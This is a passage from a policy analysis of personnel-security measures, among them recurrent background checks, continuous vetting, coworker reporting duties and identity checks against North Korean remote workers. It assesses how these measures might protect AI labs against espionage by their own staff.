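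This only works if the second step brings in new and better evidence. As the committee noted, doctors can often follow a weak screening test with a more accurate one, but no more accurate test exists to follow a polygraph. Financial records can sometimes provide that evidence. Ames's bank records revealed a pattern that two polygraphs and thorough interviews had missed. The CIA had legal authority to request those records, but a lab would ordinarily need the employee's consent.

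False positives are also easier to tolerate in hiring than among existing staff, which is probably the best argument for a stricter check on applicants. Employers already turn away many applicants for weak reasons, such as a poor interview, and rejecting another 5 percent would do less harm than dismissing 250 employees. The lab would still lose some good researchers, and if the check focused on foreign ties, most of the people rejected would be those with family abroad. The check would give some protection against applicants who already had a compromising tie, but very little against someone like Ames, who began spying 23 years after his first check.

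After these two cases, the CIA and FBI strengthened their checks on existing employees. In March 1994, CIA director R. James Woolsey said he planned to make all staff file detailed financial reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA to Require All Employees to File Financial Reports*. After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI added a polygraph to the reinvestigation it was supposed to carry out every five years, and by June 2003 it said it was also giving random polygraphs.

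## Do recurrent checks work against recruitment after hiring?

A repeated check might find a tie that forms years after hiring, which a check at hiring can't. The screening programs and the clearance system both repeat their checks in several ways, which differ mainly in how long an event can go unnoticed and which events count.

### How each repeat check works

The simplest recurrent check happens at renewal. A port card lasts five years, and TSA assesses the holder again before issuing a new one, according to the Homeland Security inspector general's audit *TWIC Background Checks are Not as Reliable as They Could Be* (2016). Someone who commits a listed crime soon after getting the card could therefore keep it for nearly five years. To prevent this, cardholders are supposed to tell TSA and give up the card if prosecutors charge them with a listed crime.

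Between renewals, TSA keeps matching cardholders against the terrorist watchlist. Software scores how closely a worker's details match a listed person's, and an analyst decides whether they are the same person. The automated matching adds little delay, but an agency must first suspect someone of terrorism and put them on the list, which takes much longer.

Rap Back is an FBI service that reports new criminal activity by people whose fingerprints it keeps. If police arrest an enrolled worker and send in the prints, the FBI notifies the agency that enrolled the worker, and that agency decides what to do. How quickly the notice arrives depends largely on the police. An arrest without fingerprinting would normally produce no notice, and neither would most arrests abroad.

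The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's access rule, 10 CFR 73.56, requires nuclear plants to update a worker's criminal and credit history at least every five years. The interval is three years for certain jobs, including reactor operators, armed guards and computer network administrators. Workers in these jobs also need a new psychological assessment every five years. The network administrators are probably the closest match to AI lab staff who look after model weights.

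Clearance holders used to face a full reinvestigation every few years. Continuous vetting has largely replaced those reinvestigations under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which investigates most clearance applicants, runs the main service. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* lists seven categories of alert: terrorism, foreign travel, financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and eligibility. DCSA first checks that an alert is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators then gather the facts, and adjudicators decide whether the person keeps the clearance.

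The change is recent and unfinished. DCSA stopped offering routine reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June. Cleared contractors now update their questionnaire every five years instead, as DCSA announced in May. They began joining Rap Back in larger numbers only this year, after a pilot, according to a February DCSA announcement. The council, which oversees the reform, rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

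| Repeat check | Data source | Delay between event and alert | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port card renewal | Same records as the first check | Up to five years | TSA |
| Watchlist matching | Terrorist watchlist | Short once a name is listed, but listing may take years or never happen | TSA, with advice from the FBI |
| Rap Back | New criminal records linked to stored fingerprints | Depends on when police submit the prints | The agency that enrolled the worker |
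| Nuclear reinvestigation | Criminal and credit history, plus psychological assessment for some jobs | Up to three or five years | The plant operator |
| Continuous vetting | Criminal, terrorism, financial, credit, travel and public records | Varies by source, plus days or weeks for review | DCSA or the person's own agency |

### What the inspector general found at the ports

When DHS OIG examined the port program, TSA did not keep checking cardholders for new crimes or immigration violations. It relied on them to report themselves, which TSA officials said had happened only once since the program began in 2007. About 2.1 million cards were active at the time of the audit. The auditors found a cardholder who had not reported a charge of aggravated assault with a weapon. TSA had renewed the card anyway, because the charge had not led to a conviction.

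TSA's airport program was testing Rap Back as a remedy, and its port program planned to try IDENT, a Homeland Security fingerprint database that can report both criminal and immigration problems. TSA had no plan for comparing the two, but it agreed to set criteria and expected to do so by the end of 2016. The port trial had not started, so the audit doesn't show how many cardholders either system would have caught.

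The auditors also compared a random sample of 435 cards with four databases and found nothing disqualifying. This is only partly reassuring. Because of incompatible file formats, they could check just 116 of the cards against IDENT. Even a clean result for all 435 would be compatible with a true rate of disqualifying records of up to about 0.7 percent, or roughly 10,000 of the 1.4 million cards they sampled from.

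Some of the worst weaknesses were in how TSA handled information it already had. Adjudicators received IDENT results on applicants but ignored them because they did not understand the results. Enrollment staff had written 527,956 notes about applicants' documents, some describing apparent forgeries, but adjudicators never read them. Adjudicators also had not used section 1572.107, TSA's broad power to refuse people whom the offense list did not disqualify, against applicants with long criminal histories, because nobody had told them when it applied. A lab that copied that power would need to give its staff clearer instructions on when to use it.

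The office was also vulnerable to its own insiders. An adjudicator could pick a case, decide it and then do the quality review of that decision. If an analyst dismissed a possible watchlist match, no one looked at it again, so a careless or corrupt analyst could let a suspect through. TSA said it would require a second review when an analyst rejected one of the strongest matches. Any lab that builds a vetting office should expect foreign intelligence services to target the people who work there.

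### What federal continuous vetting produces

The federal system for clearance holders uses more data than any of the port checks, and its alerts have increased as enrollment has grown. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that about 30,000 alerts a quarter needed review in fiscal year 2023, and over 100,000 did in April to June 2025.

The number then seems to have fallen. The council's chart has no figures, but Ashley Jones estimated them by measuring its bars in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board's blog. She estimated that alerts containing new information peaked near 125,000 in July to September 2025 and dropped to about 50,000 in each of the next two quarters. The reason for the drop is unclear.

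An earlier *Quarterly Progress Report* gives about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter. An actionable alert is one that someone has to review, and it doesn't mean the person did anything wrong. At the same rate, a lab with 5,000 staff would get about 57 alerts a quarter, or around 225 a year. The hypothetical hiring check flagged only slightly more people than that, but these alerts would come every year.

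The only breakdown by type is old. ClearanceJobs' *Update on DoD Continuous Evaluation Alert Statistics* gives Defense Department figures up to June 2019, when about 1.35 million people were enrolled. It sorts 55,642 alerts by the kind of concern:

| Concern | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | 30,858 | 55% |
| Criminal conduct | 14,426 | 26% |
| Alcohol | 5,149 | 9% |
| Drugs | 4,204 | 8% |
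| Sexual behavior | 813 | 1% |
| Allegiance to the United States | 183 | Under 1% |
| Personal conduct | 9 | Under 1% |
| Foreign influence or foreign preference | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row probably reflects the data that the system searched at the time, so some of these people could still have had risky foreign ties. In 2022 a DCSA summary still described foreign travel monitoring as a future step. Today's mix may therefore include more foreign matters, but more recent figures by type are not public.

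It is also hard to say how many alerts lead to action. The council's reports do not count the suspensions or revocations that follow, so the evidence is indirect:

- At the Department of Homeland Security, 92 percent of alerts were low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high, according to Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*.
- The Energy Department reinvestigates people only if it can't resolve an alert or something they reported themselves. It decided 50 such cases among its contractors in the last quarter of 2025, according to the minutes and slides of NISPPAC (2026), a committee on security at companies with classified work.
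- The Defense Department office that reviews formal cases against contractors' clearances handled 1,024 in a year, including new applicants. Its director told NISPPAC that 98 percent of all applications and reinvestigations end favorably.
- DCSA's stock of open investigations arising from alerts tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in April to June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Supplemental Metrics*. This shows that many alerts need more than a glance, but not how the cases end.

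So most alerts seem to end without the person losing a clearance. All these figures need some caution, because GAO found in December 2025 that more than 60 percent of the clearance data it reviewed from seven agencies was unreliable. Jamison also reports that Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter, which is hard to reconcile with the council's much lower totals for the whole government. The Homeland Security figure may be a count of raw database hits.

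Reviews also take time. Jamison put Homeland Security's average at 13 days, but the slides from March show averages of about 15 to 71 days in different parts of the department. A contractors' representative complained that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new positions. An engineer at a lab might likewise have to wait weeks to join a project because of an old debt.

### Timing transfers better than content

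Continuous vetting finds some problems sooner. DCSA estimates that this vetting identifies troubling behavior three years earlier for people in high-risk positions and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk positions. The first estimate is plausible because, under the old schedule that Ashley Jones describes, people with Top Secret clearances were reinvestigated every six years, so the next reinvestigation would have come an average of three years after an event.

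Continuous vetting has also worked against terrorism. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes a person with ties to known or suspected terrorists. William Lietzau, then DCSA's director, said the agency received and confirmed an alert about the person eight years before their next reinvestigation was due. Police arrested the person. In this case the government had a list of the people it was worried about and could match names against it.

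A lab has the same reason to want early warning, because a recruited employee can do years of damage between scheduled reviews. But a faster check helps only if recruitment shows up in the records it searches. When a foreign service pays or threatens an employee, there is usually no arrest, and the employee does not become a suspected terrorist.

Suppose a lab hires an engineer with a clean record and enrolls him in every feed on the day he starts. The table covers his first three years. The first results column is for the feeds a port-style program would use, and the second is for the wider set used for clearance holders.

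| Month | What happens | Arrests and watchlist | Credit, financial activity and travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | He starts work with a car loan and no criminal record. | No alert | No alert |
| 9 | At a conference in Singapore, a consultant praises his talk and takes him to dinner. | No alert | One foreign trip, the same as several colleagues |
| 12 | The consultant's firm pays him $3,000 for a paper based on public research. | No alert | No alert |
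| 18 | The firm asks how his lab organizes its training runs and pays $12,000 to his brother's company for the answer. | No alert | Probably none, unless a bank finds the payment suspicious |
| 24 | He returns to Singapore to see the "client". | No alert | A second trip to the same city |
| 27 | He pays off the car loan early. | No alert | His credit record improves |
| 30 | He copies internal files and passes them on. | No alert | No alert |
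| 36 | The lab repeats its criminal and credit checks, as a nuclear plant would for a network administrator. | No arrests | Less debt than when he was hired |

The port-style feeds produce nothing in three years, and a port card issued on his first day would be valid for two more. The wider feeds do better, but their first hint of a pattern is his second trip to Singapore, six months after he first sold inside information, and someone would still have to question why he went. The credit feed is misleading because the foreign intelligence service's money makes him look more reliable.

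An alert might still expose him by luck. If the strain led him to drink and police arrested him for drunk driving, Rap Back would report the arrest, and a good interviewer might also learn about the recruitment. But an intelligence service that threatened his parents instead of paying him would not leave even faint financial traces. The twelve-hour trip that one of the accused Twitter employees made to the Washington area would not have appeared in a foreign travel feed either.

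The most useful fact in this example is that the consultant works for a foreign intelligence service. An American agency might know that, but none of these feeds is known to include it. To connect the engineer to the consultant, the lab or the government would need to know whom the engineer had met.

### Feeds that might help

Foreign travel is the easiest thing for the government to add to recurrent checks, because it already records border crossings. A lab would know only about trips that it paid for or that employees reported. A recruiter can avoid this check by meeting the employee in the United States or by supplying false passports, as Cuba did for Ana Montes. The check would also flag many innocent people, since researchers attend conferences abroad and foreign-born employees visit their parents.

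Travel records are more informative when employees have a duty to report their trips. A reviewer learns very little from a trip to see family, but has a reason to ask questions if the employee was supposed to report the trip and did not. The council's alert chart similarly distinguishes new information from matters that the person or someone else had already reported. Many of the unreported trips would still be ones the employee forgot to mention.

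**Outside income** is more relevant to recruitment, but the usual data are poor. Credit reports show debts and repayments but not earnings, and banks report suspicious transactions to the government rather than to employers. Within legal limits, a lab could ask employees to declare other work or provide financial statements, but a dishonest employee could leave out a payment to a relative, such as the one in the Twitter case. Some spies, such as Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, work without pay.

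Sudden wealth may also be a weaker sign of espionage at an AI lab than it was at the CIA. Aldrich Ames's cash purchase of a house stood out because he earned a government salary. A researcher who pays cash for a house may have sold shares in the company, and a reviewer who doesn't know that could spend weeks investigating an innocent person.

**Company roles abroad** may be the best of the three for a lab to check. Many countries publish at least part of their company registers, so a lab can sometimes search them without a government's help. A hidden post as chief executive of a foreign competitor is harder to explain away than a holiday or a deposit. A regular search might have found Linwei Ding's Chinese company months before Google learned of it, if he had registered it under his own name.

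An intelligence service could get around this feed by putting a relative or a stranger on the register, or by paying the employee as a consultant with no formal role, as in the invented case. The feed is therefore more likely to catch an entrepreneur like Ding than an agent working for a professional service. Matching names across alphabets also produces mistakes, especially when thousands of people share a name, and some real matches will be dormant family businesses.

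## Does observation by colleagues and supervisors carry over to AI labs?

Nuclear plants require workers to watch each other. Of everything in the non-clearance programs, this duty looks closest to what an AI lab needs, because it can reveal a problem that has left no record. No database feed would have picked up the dinner in Singapore where a consultant courted the hypothetical engineer, but several of the engineer's colleagues went to the same conference, and one of them might have seen it. Colleagues also know what a person works on and which questions would be odd coming from them.

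### How nuclear plants do it

The duty comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, which also sets the plants' repeat checks. It covers anyone who may enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort, along with guards and the officials who decide on access. It also covers anyone whose job would let them harm a plant's safety or security electronically, even from another site. At an AI lab, the closest equivalent to that last group would be an engineer who administers the computing clusters from home.

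These workers have to learn what to look for before they get access, and they must pass a comprehensive exam. Anyone who fails takes remedial training and retakes it. About every 12 months, they repeat the training or retake the exam. Plants can teach the material by video or assigned reading, so a lab could afford something similar.

Workers must then report any "questionable behavior patterns or activities" they see in others. They can tell a supervisor, another designated manager, or the plant's reviewing official, who decides whether people keep their access. A supervisor who receives a report must pass it on promptly, and the reviewing official must then reassess the reported worker's access in light of what the plant already knows about them. A report doesn't suspend access automatically, but an official who has reason to doubt the worker's trustworthiness must withdraw or end it while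 the inquiry continues.

Supervisors also review each worker once a year. A supervisor who has not seen enough of a worker to form a reasonable opinion must interview them. Workers must report their own arrests and criminal charges, and the reviewing official must consider each report the day it arrives.

An older version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations gave this duty only to supervisors and managers, who were to look for changes in behavior that could lead to harm if nobody dealt with them. The current rule, which plants first had to follow by March 31, 2010, gives it to everyone with access. Between the two versions, in January 2003, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued an order on access programs. The details of the resulting changes are protected information, according to the Federal Register, so it is hard to tell how much of the wider duty was a response to terrorism.

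### What the plants are watching for

Much of the observation at nuclear plants is meant to catch workers who are unfit to do their jobs. A companion rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Behavioral observation*, requires observers who can recognize signs of illegal drugs, drinking on duty, fatigue and other impairment. Many of these signs, such as slurred speech or falling asleep at a console, are visible to an untrained person. The access rule adds hostile intent, with sabotage as its example. It also covers risks to "the common defense and security", a phrase broad enough to include espionage, although the rule doesn't mention spying.

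The signs that colleagues and supervisors can notice overlap only partly with the signs of espionage. Heavy drinking might have drawn attention to Aldrich Ames, but Robert Hanssen had no drinking problem. Impaired workers often can't hide their impairment, whereas a spy benefits from being reliable and well liked. A saboteur also has to interfere with the plant at some point, while a spy may only have to do the job and remember what it involves. Of the 83 people whom Jaros and colleagues studied for taking Defense Department material, ten memorized it instead of physically removing anything, which their coworkers could not have seen.

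### Do colleagues notice and report?

The best evidence comes from the clearance system, which imposes a similar duty. The Defense Department has required supervisors to report security concerns since at least 1979 and coworkers since 1987. *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) concluded that very few people make these reports, based on interviews with 45 security and other managers at 20 federal agencies, focus groups with supervisors and employees, and a review of earlier research.

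One of the earlier studies covered 864 people who lost their clearances in fiscal year 1998. Coworkers supplied at most about 1 percent of the damaging information in these cases. Supervisors supplied 13 percent for military personnel but only 4 or 5 percent for civilians and contractors, who are more like the staff of an AI lab. Another study found that coworkers provided relevant information in 1 percent of the Defense Department reinvestigations in which investigators spoke to them. This is weaker evidence that coworkers stay silent, because most people under routine reinvestigation have presumably done nothing worth reporting.

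People in the focus groups said they would report a real threat but were reluctant to report drinking, debts or marital trouble. They often could not see what these had to do with security, and they feared that reporting them would hurt a colleague or themselves. "You don't want to play God," one supervisor said. Participants also found the official instructions too vague to follow.

Even a plain breach of the rules can look innocent to someone who likes the person. Jerry Whitworth, a Navy communications specialist in John Walker's spy ring, copied a sensitive communications line without permission, kept classified papers in his locker and took others home. His colleagues knew but assumed he was trying to keep up with his work, and none reported it before his arrest.

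The case of Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, shows that reporting can work. His supervisor had caught him lying and noticed that he was requesting so many Top Secret documents that the clerk logging them could hardly keep up. The supervisor wanted to get rid of him as a poor employee but didn't suspect spying. At the end of one work week, a coworker saw Pollard leave with a parcel of Top Secret papers and join his wife in a car, and reported it. Wood and Marshall-Mies credit his arrest to the two men's combined observations.

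The figures from Jaros and colleagues are more encouraging. In 32 of their 83 cases, someone noticed worrying behavior before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. But all 83 people were caught, and being reported makes getting caught more likely, so the true share of observers who report is probably lower. The cases also come from public sources, which would often miss a colleague who noticed something and kept quiet. In 21 cases the thief had told an outsider about the thefts, which is much better evidence than a change in mood. In nine of these, the outsider was a professional colleague.

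A report also has to reach someone who can use it. *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) compared serious events recorded in Defense Department databases with reports in the department's clearance system. Depending on how strict the matching was, 91 to 98 percent of positive drug tests and 86 to 93 percent of arrests had no matching report. Coworkers' reluctance to report can't explain these gaps, because a testing laboratory or a police force had already documented each event. The information didn't get from the office that had it to the office that needed it. AI labs therefore have good reason to copy the nuclear rule's requirement that every report go to one named official.

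### Teixeira and Montes

Jack Teixeira, an airman in an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared top-secret information with other users of the chat service Discord. He was arrested in April 2023, at age 21 (Stars and Stripes, 2023), and later pleaded guilty. According to Air Force memos that prosecutors filed in court, his superiors warned him in September and October 2022, after he took notes on classified intelligence and kept looking into subjects outside his job.

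The Air Force inspector general found that members of Teixeira's unit knew of as many as four incidents, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. A smaller group knew more and deliberately withheld some details because they feared how security officials would react. Task & Purpose quotes the finding that three people "understood their duty to report" and intentionally did not. The inspector general found that people knew Teixeira was seeking out intelligence he did not need, but found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was leaking.

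The Air Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023). Teixeira was not working for a foreign intelligence service, but a recruited insider might well search for secrets in the same way. His colleagues recognized the sign and kept silent, even though it directly concerned security, so the case is an exception to what the focus groups had said about reporting real threats. A lab that copied only the duty to report could expect some of its staff to keep silent too.

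A colleague did report Ana Montes, the Cuban agent at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). By the FBI's account, the colleague told a security official in 1996, on little more than a hunch, that Montes might be under Cuban influence. The official interviewed her, and she admitted nothing. The Washington Times (2007) dates the first suspicion to April 1996 and notes that DIA did not move her to a less sensitive post. The Washington Times (2003) dates it to 1994 and reports that DIA and the FBI could not prove anything. The FBI arrested her on September 21, 2001, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005). The arrest therefore came at least five years, and perhaps seven, after the first suspicion.

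DIA's handling of this was understandable, because a hunch is poor evidence and Montes was a respected analyst who received a national award for her intelligence work. If DIA had removed everyone whom a colleague found suspicious, it would have lost many loyal people. The report became useful in 2000, when the security official learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent and thought of Montes. The inspector general considered the investigation after she became a suspect "a model of efficiency and effectiveness".

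Vague reports may therefore be worth keeping for a limited time, under tight control, even when they don't justify action. At a lab, they would help only if someone later supplied the rest of the evidence. The FBI did so in the Montes case, but a lab has no comparable source of its own.

### The critical path

Many security offices organize these signs with a model from Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, which the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published in 2015. On their account, a troubled employee becomes dangerous in stages:

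- The person brings a predisposition to the job, such as a psychiatric or drinking problem, a difficult personality, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people with hostile or competing interests.
- Stress makes it worse. This may be a death in the family, debt, or trouble at work.
- The person then behaves in ways that others can see, such as arguing with colleagues, breaking security rules or hiding foreign travel.
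- The organization responds badly, either by ignoring the signs or by humiliating or abruptly dismissing the person.

Risk rises as these factors build up, but Shaw and Sellers stress that few people with the predispositions ever do harm, and that good management can stop someone who is heading that way. Their model gives supervisors an alternative to accusing people. An employee who is drinking after a bereavement, for example, needs help whether or not a foreign intelligence service has noticed him.

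The evidence comes mostly from studies of people who were caught. In one study of insiders that Shaw and Sellers cite, 92 percent had at least one bad experience at work before giving information to a foreign government. In another, 20 of 24 convicted spies had difficulties with alcohol. The 92 percent figure comes from an unpublished manuscript, which Shaw and Sellers also cite for the claim that the stages tend to occur in this order.

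Neither figure comes with a comparison group of ordinary employees. Bad experiences at work include a poor review, a stressful office or a quarrel, and most people have had one. If 60 percent of the innocent staff at the invented lab had, learning that an employee had had such an experience would raise the chance that the person was a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 650.

Other data fit the model less well. Jaros and colleagues found a setback at work that contributed to the decision to steal in only 20 of their 83 cases, and alcohol problems in only 12, though public sources probably missed some of these. They also found no demographic profile, except that nearly all the thieves were men. But 74 of the 83 showed no sign of having taken the job in order to steal, which supports the model's basic idea that people change after they are hired.

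A more basic criticism is that the model depends on insiders standing out, so it may describe an angry or unstable insider well and miss a calm one who never causes trouble. Shaw and Sellers apply it to Montes, noting that she alienated colleagues and reportedly left an urgent meeting at the Pentagon during a crisis. Such details are easy to find once someone is known to be a spy. Their claim that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts" is also hard to test, since an investigator can nearly always find something wrong with a person who has committed one.

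Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that the science is in its infancy and that its ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established". In a later article, *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw warns that managers can overreact to harmless personal ties and so raise the risk. The model is probably most useful for deciding how to treat someone who has already given cause for concern, but it is a poor basis for asking 5,000 employees to look for spies.

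### What changes at an AI lab

Nuclear plants have written procedures, assigned stations and fixed shifts, so a worker in the wrong place stands out. Research is less regular. Many researchers are hired for their curiosity, and good ones ask other teams about their results. Teixeira's searches were suspicious because his job did not call for them. If a lab lets every researcher open every document, nobody can tell when one of them is reading something they shouldn't. The lab has to limit access before it can ask staff to report people who exceed those limits.

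Colleagues see less of each other when they work remotely. They still read each other's messages and code, but they don't know who is in the room or what else is on the desk. Frequent job changes have a similar effect, because a manager who has known someone for four months can't tell whether their behavior has changed. The nuclear rule calls for an interview when a supervisor has seen too little of a worker, and AI labs could easily do the same. The interview would work better if the interviewer asked about outside work and whether anyone has approached the worker in an unusual way, rather than trying to judge the worker's character in general.

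Official lists of warning signs also need editing, because some of the signs match ordinary behavior at an AI lab. A U.S. Army leaflet includes repeated or unrequired work outside normal hours, though it adds that not every sign is definitive. At a lab, monitoring a long training run can involve the same hours. DCSA's *Reporting the Threat* includes attempts to gain more access by volunteering for duties beyond one's normal job, which an ambitious new hire may also do.

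The invented lab shows how much the choice of sign matters. Suppose two of its five spies often work late, and so do 40 percent of everyone else. Reporting late workers would produce about 2,000 names, and spies would be no more common among them than in the whole staff. If instead two of the spies and 1 percent of everyone else kept trying to open restricted files unrelated to their work, reporting them would produce about 52 names. Most of those reports would still be mistaken, but a small team could look into all of them.

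Known cases include specific signs that colleagues could notice. Alfozan allegedly visited a conference room he had no reason to use. Prosecutors alleged in Linwei Ding's 2024 indictment that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, which made it look as if he were at work. A colleague with clear instructions might have refused and reported the request.

The table sorts some possible signs on this basis. The sorting is a judgment drawn from the cases and the research, and no one has tested it at a lab.

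| Sign | Common innocent explanation | Should a colleague report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving model weights, source code or unreleased research to a personal account or device | Convenience | Yes, at once |
| Entering a restricted room, or leaving a recording device in one, without a work reason | A mistake about the room | Yes |
| Asking a colleague to scan a badge or lend a login | A forgotten badge | Yes |
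| Seeking files or projects outside one's work | Curiosity, or a planned transfer | Yes, if it continues after a refusal or the person gives a false reason |
| Hiding paid work for another company | Forgetting to declare it | Yes |
| Working late or alone | Deadlines, training runs, colleagues in other time zones | No, unless something more specific happens |
| Stress, drinking or money trouble | Ordinary life | Offer help; report only a risk to safety or security |
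| Birthplace, accent, language, relatives abroad or visits home | Ordinary life | No |

The last row matters because many AI researchers were born abroad. A clearance adjudicator weighing foreign ties at least has written guidelines and other evidence, while a colleague has only a personal sense of what seems odd and may find a phone call in Mandarin more suspicious than one in French. Colleagues' reports of foreign ties would mostly identify innocent people. They could also drive away the staff whom a foreign service is most likely to approach and whose cooperation the lab needs, as the China Initiative drove away some scientists. If a lab needs to ask about foreign ties, it should ask everyone in a sensitive job the same questions and have trained staff assess the answers.

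One nuclear provision would be particularly risky to copy. A separate section of the 2026 Code of Federal Regulations requires workers in some programs to report behavior on and off the site, including information about a person's "character or reputation". In a diverse workforce, a duty that broad would invite gossip and prejudice.

The research on reporting supports giving employees a short list of behaviors to report. Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended that PERSEREC write such a list with examples, leave out personal problems and test the draft on ordinary employees. PERSEREC later produced a list, and ODNI's *Personnel Security* page describes the behaviors on it as serious and requiring "little or no speculation". *Supervisors as a Security Sensor*, from the research organization MITRE, describes another approach, which uses examples of insider risk written for particular roles. The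 examples are meant to help supervisors report more without relying on a profile. A lab could similarly give different lists to recruiters and to the engineers who handle model weights.

A lab could also limit the formal duty to people with sensitive access. In 2019, PERSEREC similarly concluded that a set of employee assessment tools was suitable for high-risk positions but not for everyone with a clearance. Computer logs will detect some signs better than any colleague. When Ali Alzabarah accessed thousands of Twitter accounts in a day, someone sitting beside him would only have seen an engineer typing. After the arrest at OpenAI, researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on what employees can reach.

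### Staff who raise safety concerns

An employee who thinks a model is dangerous may ask for test results from another team, keep copies of documents, complain about managers and talk to a lawyer or regulator. A colleague could mistake almost all of this for preparation to steal. A manager could also use a security report to punish a critic, and fear of this alone might keep others quiet.

The research on insiders doesn't always separate dissenters from spies. Shaw and Sellers discuss Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who gave secrets to the press and to WikiLeaks, alongside people who spied for money. The 83 cases that Jaros and colleagues examine include Thomas Drake, a National Security Agency official who objected to domestic spying. Training based on such cases could easily teach staff that dissent is a warning sign.

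Evidence of deliberate misuse is harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists describes a Defense Department official who claimed that the CIA had invented an allegation against him because he had exposed flaws in its analysis. The inspector general considered the claim outside the scope of the inquiry and referred it elsewhere, so it remains unproven. But even an honest mistake can do serious damage. David Tenenbaum, an Army employee, lost his access to classified information in 1997 over unsubstantiated allegations, according to the DoD Inspector General. He did not get his clearance back until 2003. He sued for discrimination, but the court dismissed the case because it could not review a clearance decision.

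Wood and Marshall-Mies emphasize confidentiality more than any other safeguard. They wanted only security managers to know who had made a report, if the reporter asked for confidentiality. The nuclear rule similarly lets a plant withhold the source's name from the accused. This protects someone who reports a powerful colleague, but also someone who reports a critic out of spite. A lab should therefore record the reporter's name, even if it keeps the name secret, so that the reviewing official can notice when a manager keeps reporting people who disagree with him.

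A lab that copies the duty to report from nuclear plants would also need to copy a second protection, the federal rule (10 CFR 50.7) that forbids plants to retaliate against workers who raise safety concerns with their employer or the government. An equivalent lab policy could state that criticism, internal complaints and contact with a regulator or lawyer are never reportable in themselves. Reports about anyone who has raised a safety concern could go to a reviewer outside that person's management, and ultimately to the board.

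The hardest decision is whether to suspend a worker's access during an inquiry. Each day of delay may let a spy take more files, but suspending access on a mistaken suspicion may lock a whistleblower out of the evidence. As a compromise, the lab could quickly suspend access to the weights and source code but preserve the person's own messages and documents where an independent reviewer can see them. Someone who wants to show that a model failed a safety test may need the test results, but would rarely need a copy of the model.

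## Do identity checks, access limits and appeal rights carry over?

A background check is only useful if the applicant is the person named on the form. The port program checks this in person. Applicants bring identity and immigration documents to an enrollment center, where staff fingerprint them, according to the National Employment Law Project's *A Worker's Guide to the Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2007). The Code of Federal Regulations also requires a biometric, such as a fingerprint, to verify the applicant's identity.

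Fingerprints can uncover a criminal record under another name, and they make it hard for someone else to take the applicant's place later. But if the applicant has no American record, fingerprints can't show whether the name is real. Checking the name then depends on identity documents and on staff who act on signs of forgery. TSA's adjudicators failed to act on such signs when auditors examined the port program.

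### Remote workers from North Korea

Identity fraud is easiest when an employer never meets the worker, and North Korea has exploited this for years. A skilled programmer, often living in China or Russia, applies for a remote job under a stolen or purchased identity. A paid helper may do the interview. The company sends a laptop to an American address, where another helper keeps it running, often alongside many others. Investigators call this a laptop farm. The programmer controls the laptop from abroad, so he appears to be working in the United States. The wages go to an account in someone else's name, and most of the money ends up with the North Korean government.

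Greig (2026) reported in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The Justice Department also announced charges against two Americans, whom it accuses of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. That averages about $43,000 per company, so many of the jobs were probably short. Cases announced in November 2025 involved more than 136 companies and $2.2 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes*.

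These prosecutions cover a small part of the problem. The US Treasury estimated that the schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*.

Most of these workers seem to want a salary more than secrets, and the victims Greig lists are in fields such as healthcare and retail. But IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments issued in July, also links them to the theft of data and cryptocurrency. Some have threatened to leak a company's data unless it pays them. An intelligence service that wanted an AI lab's source code could use the same method and might need only one successful applicant.

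Anthropic reported in its 2026 share-offering filing that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). This warning describes something that has happened, although companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings. Anthropic's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The warning does not include the number of applicants, the country behind them, if any, or whether Anthropic hired any of them.

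### What a stand-in can get past

The July alert recommends in-person interviews, but North Korea has started to adapt to these too. The FBI warned in October that North Koreans were paying Americans to attend interviews, take drug tests and submit fingerprints, according to Greig. A port-style enrollment could therefore collect the fingerprints of an American with a clean record, who then lets someone else do the job.

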